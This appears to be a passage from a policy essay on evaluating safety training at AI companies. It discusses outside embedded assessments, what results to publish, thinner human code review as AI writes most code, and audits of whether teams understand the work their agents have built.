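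The first assessments are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one with a team of six. Both examine models, not staff training. Four months would be enough to judge a sample of past decisions, but not to follow 60 teams through a staged introduction of the training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would suit a training study much better.

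Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A log of unrepaired security faults would help attackers, and lawyers could demand it in a lawsuit. Managers worried about lawsuits might discourage written objections, which would ruin the study. Employees need protection too, because a log entry identifies whoever objected to a colleague's launch. The researchers should use codes in place of names, and managers should not see anyone's written cases.

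Most of what outsiders need is not secret, however. The company could publish the plan before the study starts and later report the number of teams and releases, the share of changed releases in each group with its margin of error, the judges' findings, and any departure from the plan. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security fault, but a group average doesn't expose a fault that needs fixing. The company should also agree in advance to publish a disappointing result, or the public will hear only about the courses that worked. If it insists on removing something, the researchers should at least be able to say so. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

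### When AI writes most of the code

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A course on writing safer code will have little effect if engineers no longer write the code. Engineers still choose what to ask agents to do, which permissions to grant and what to approve, so the study should measure those choices.

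A person's approval of a code change may also mean less than it used to. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose to about 90% and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not have to withdraw code more often, so the thinner review had not caused an obvious rise in faults, but a reviewer who approves a change without comment leaves no evidence of having noticed anything.

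Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant question, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards broader concerns such as design and purpose. That shift could make safety training more useful, because whether an agent should have access to customers' files is a question of design. However, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Reviewers can't apply their training if they don't have time, so the log should record how many changes each person reviewed that week.

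The log also has to distinguish people's contributions from those of agents, including whether a person or an automated reviewer found each fault. An executive could approve a release in ten seconds and an agent could write convincing reasons afterwards, so people should write the concerns and reasons themselves, even if they write them clumsily. The evaluator also has to choose when to plant faults, because planting them before the automated review tests the company's whole system, while planting them after it tests the people.

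Agents can spread the effect of training to untrained teams. A trained engineer might add a rule to instructions that every team's agents use, and untrained teams would improve on the same day. The company could give trained and waiting teams separate instructions during the study, unless a rule is too important to withhold. Agents that share a model may also make the same mistakes throughout a team's releases. If this raised the within-team correlation from 0.05 to 0.15, the study would need about 1,120 releases per group instead of 570.

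The study could also compare teams that take the course with teams that receive no teaching but have its rules added to their agents' instructions. If both groups granted equally narrow permissions, the company could save its engineers the time spent on the course. People would still need to recognise faults that the rules do not cover, so the planted faults and written cases should include some.

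Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to check whether people understand what their AI agents have built. An outside auditor chooses a piece of work, gives the team responsible little notice, and questions its members for up to about 90 minutes without letting AI answer for them. The team passes if at least one person can explain each important part. Nobody faces discipline for a poor result, but a failure halts any release that depends on the work. No AI company appears to have tried this yet.

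These audits could provide another outcome for a training study, since people are unlikely to raise concerns about a system they do not understand. The auditors would have to choose work at random from trained and untrained teams, and a failure should not automatically halt releases during the study, because the audits would then change the decisions being measured. The study would also need many more audits than ordinary supervision does. If 25% of work would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but detecting whether a course lowers the failure rate from 25% to 15% would take about 250 audits in each group.
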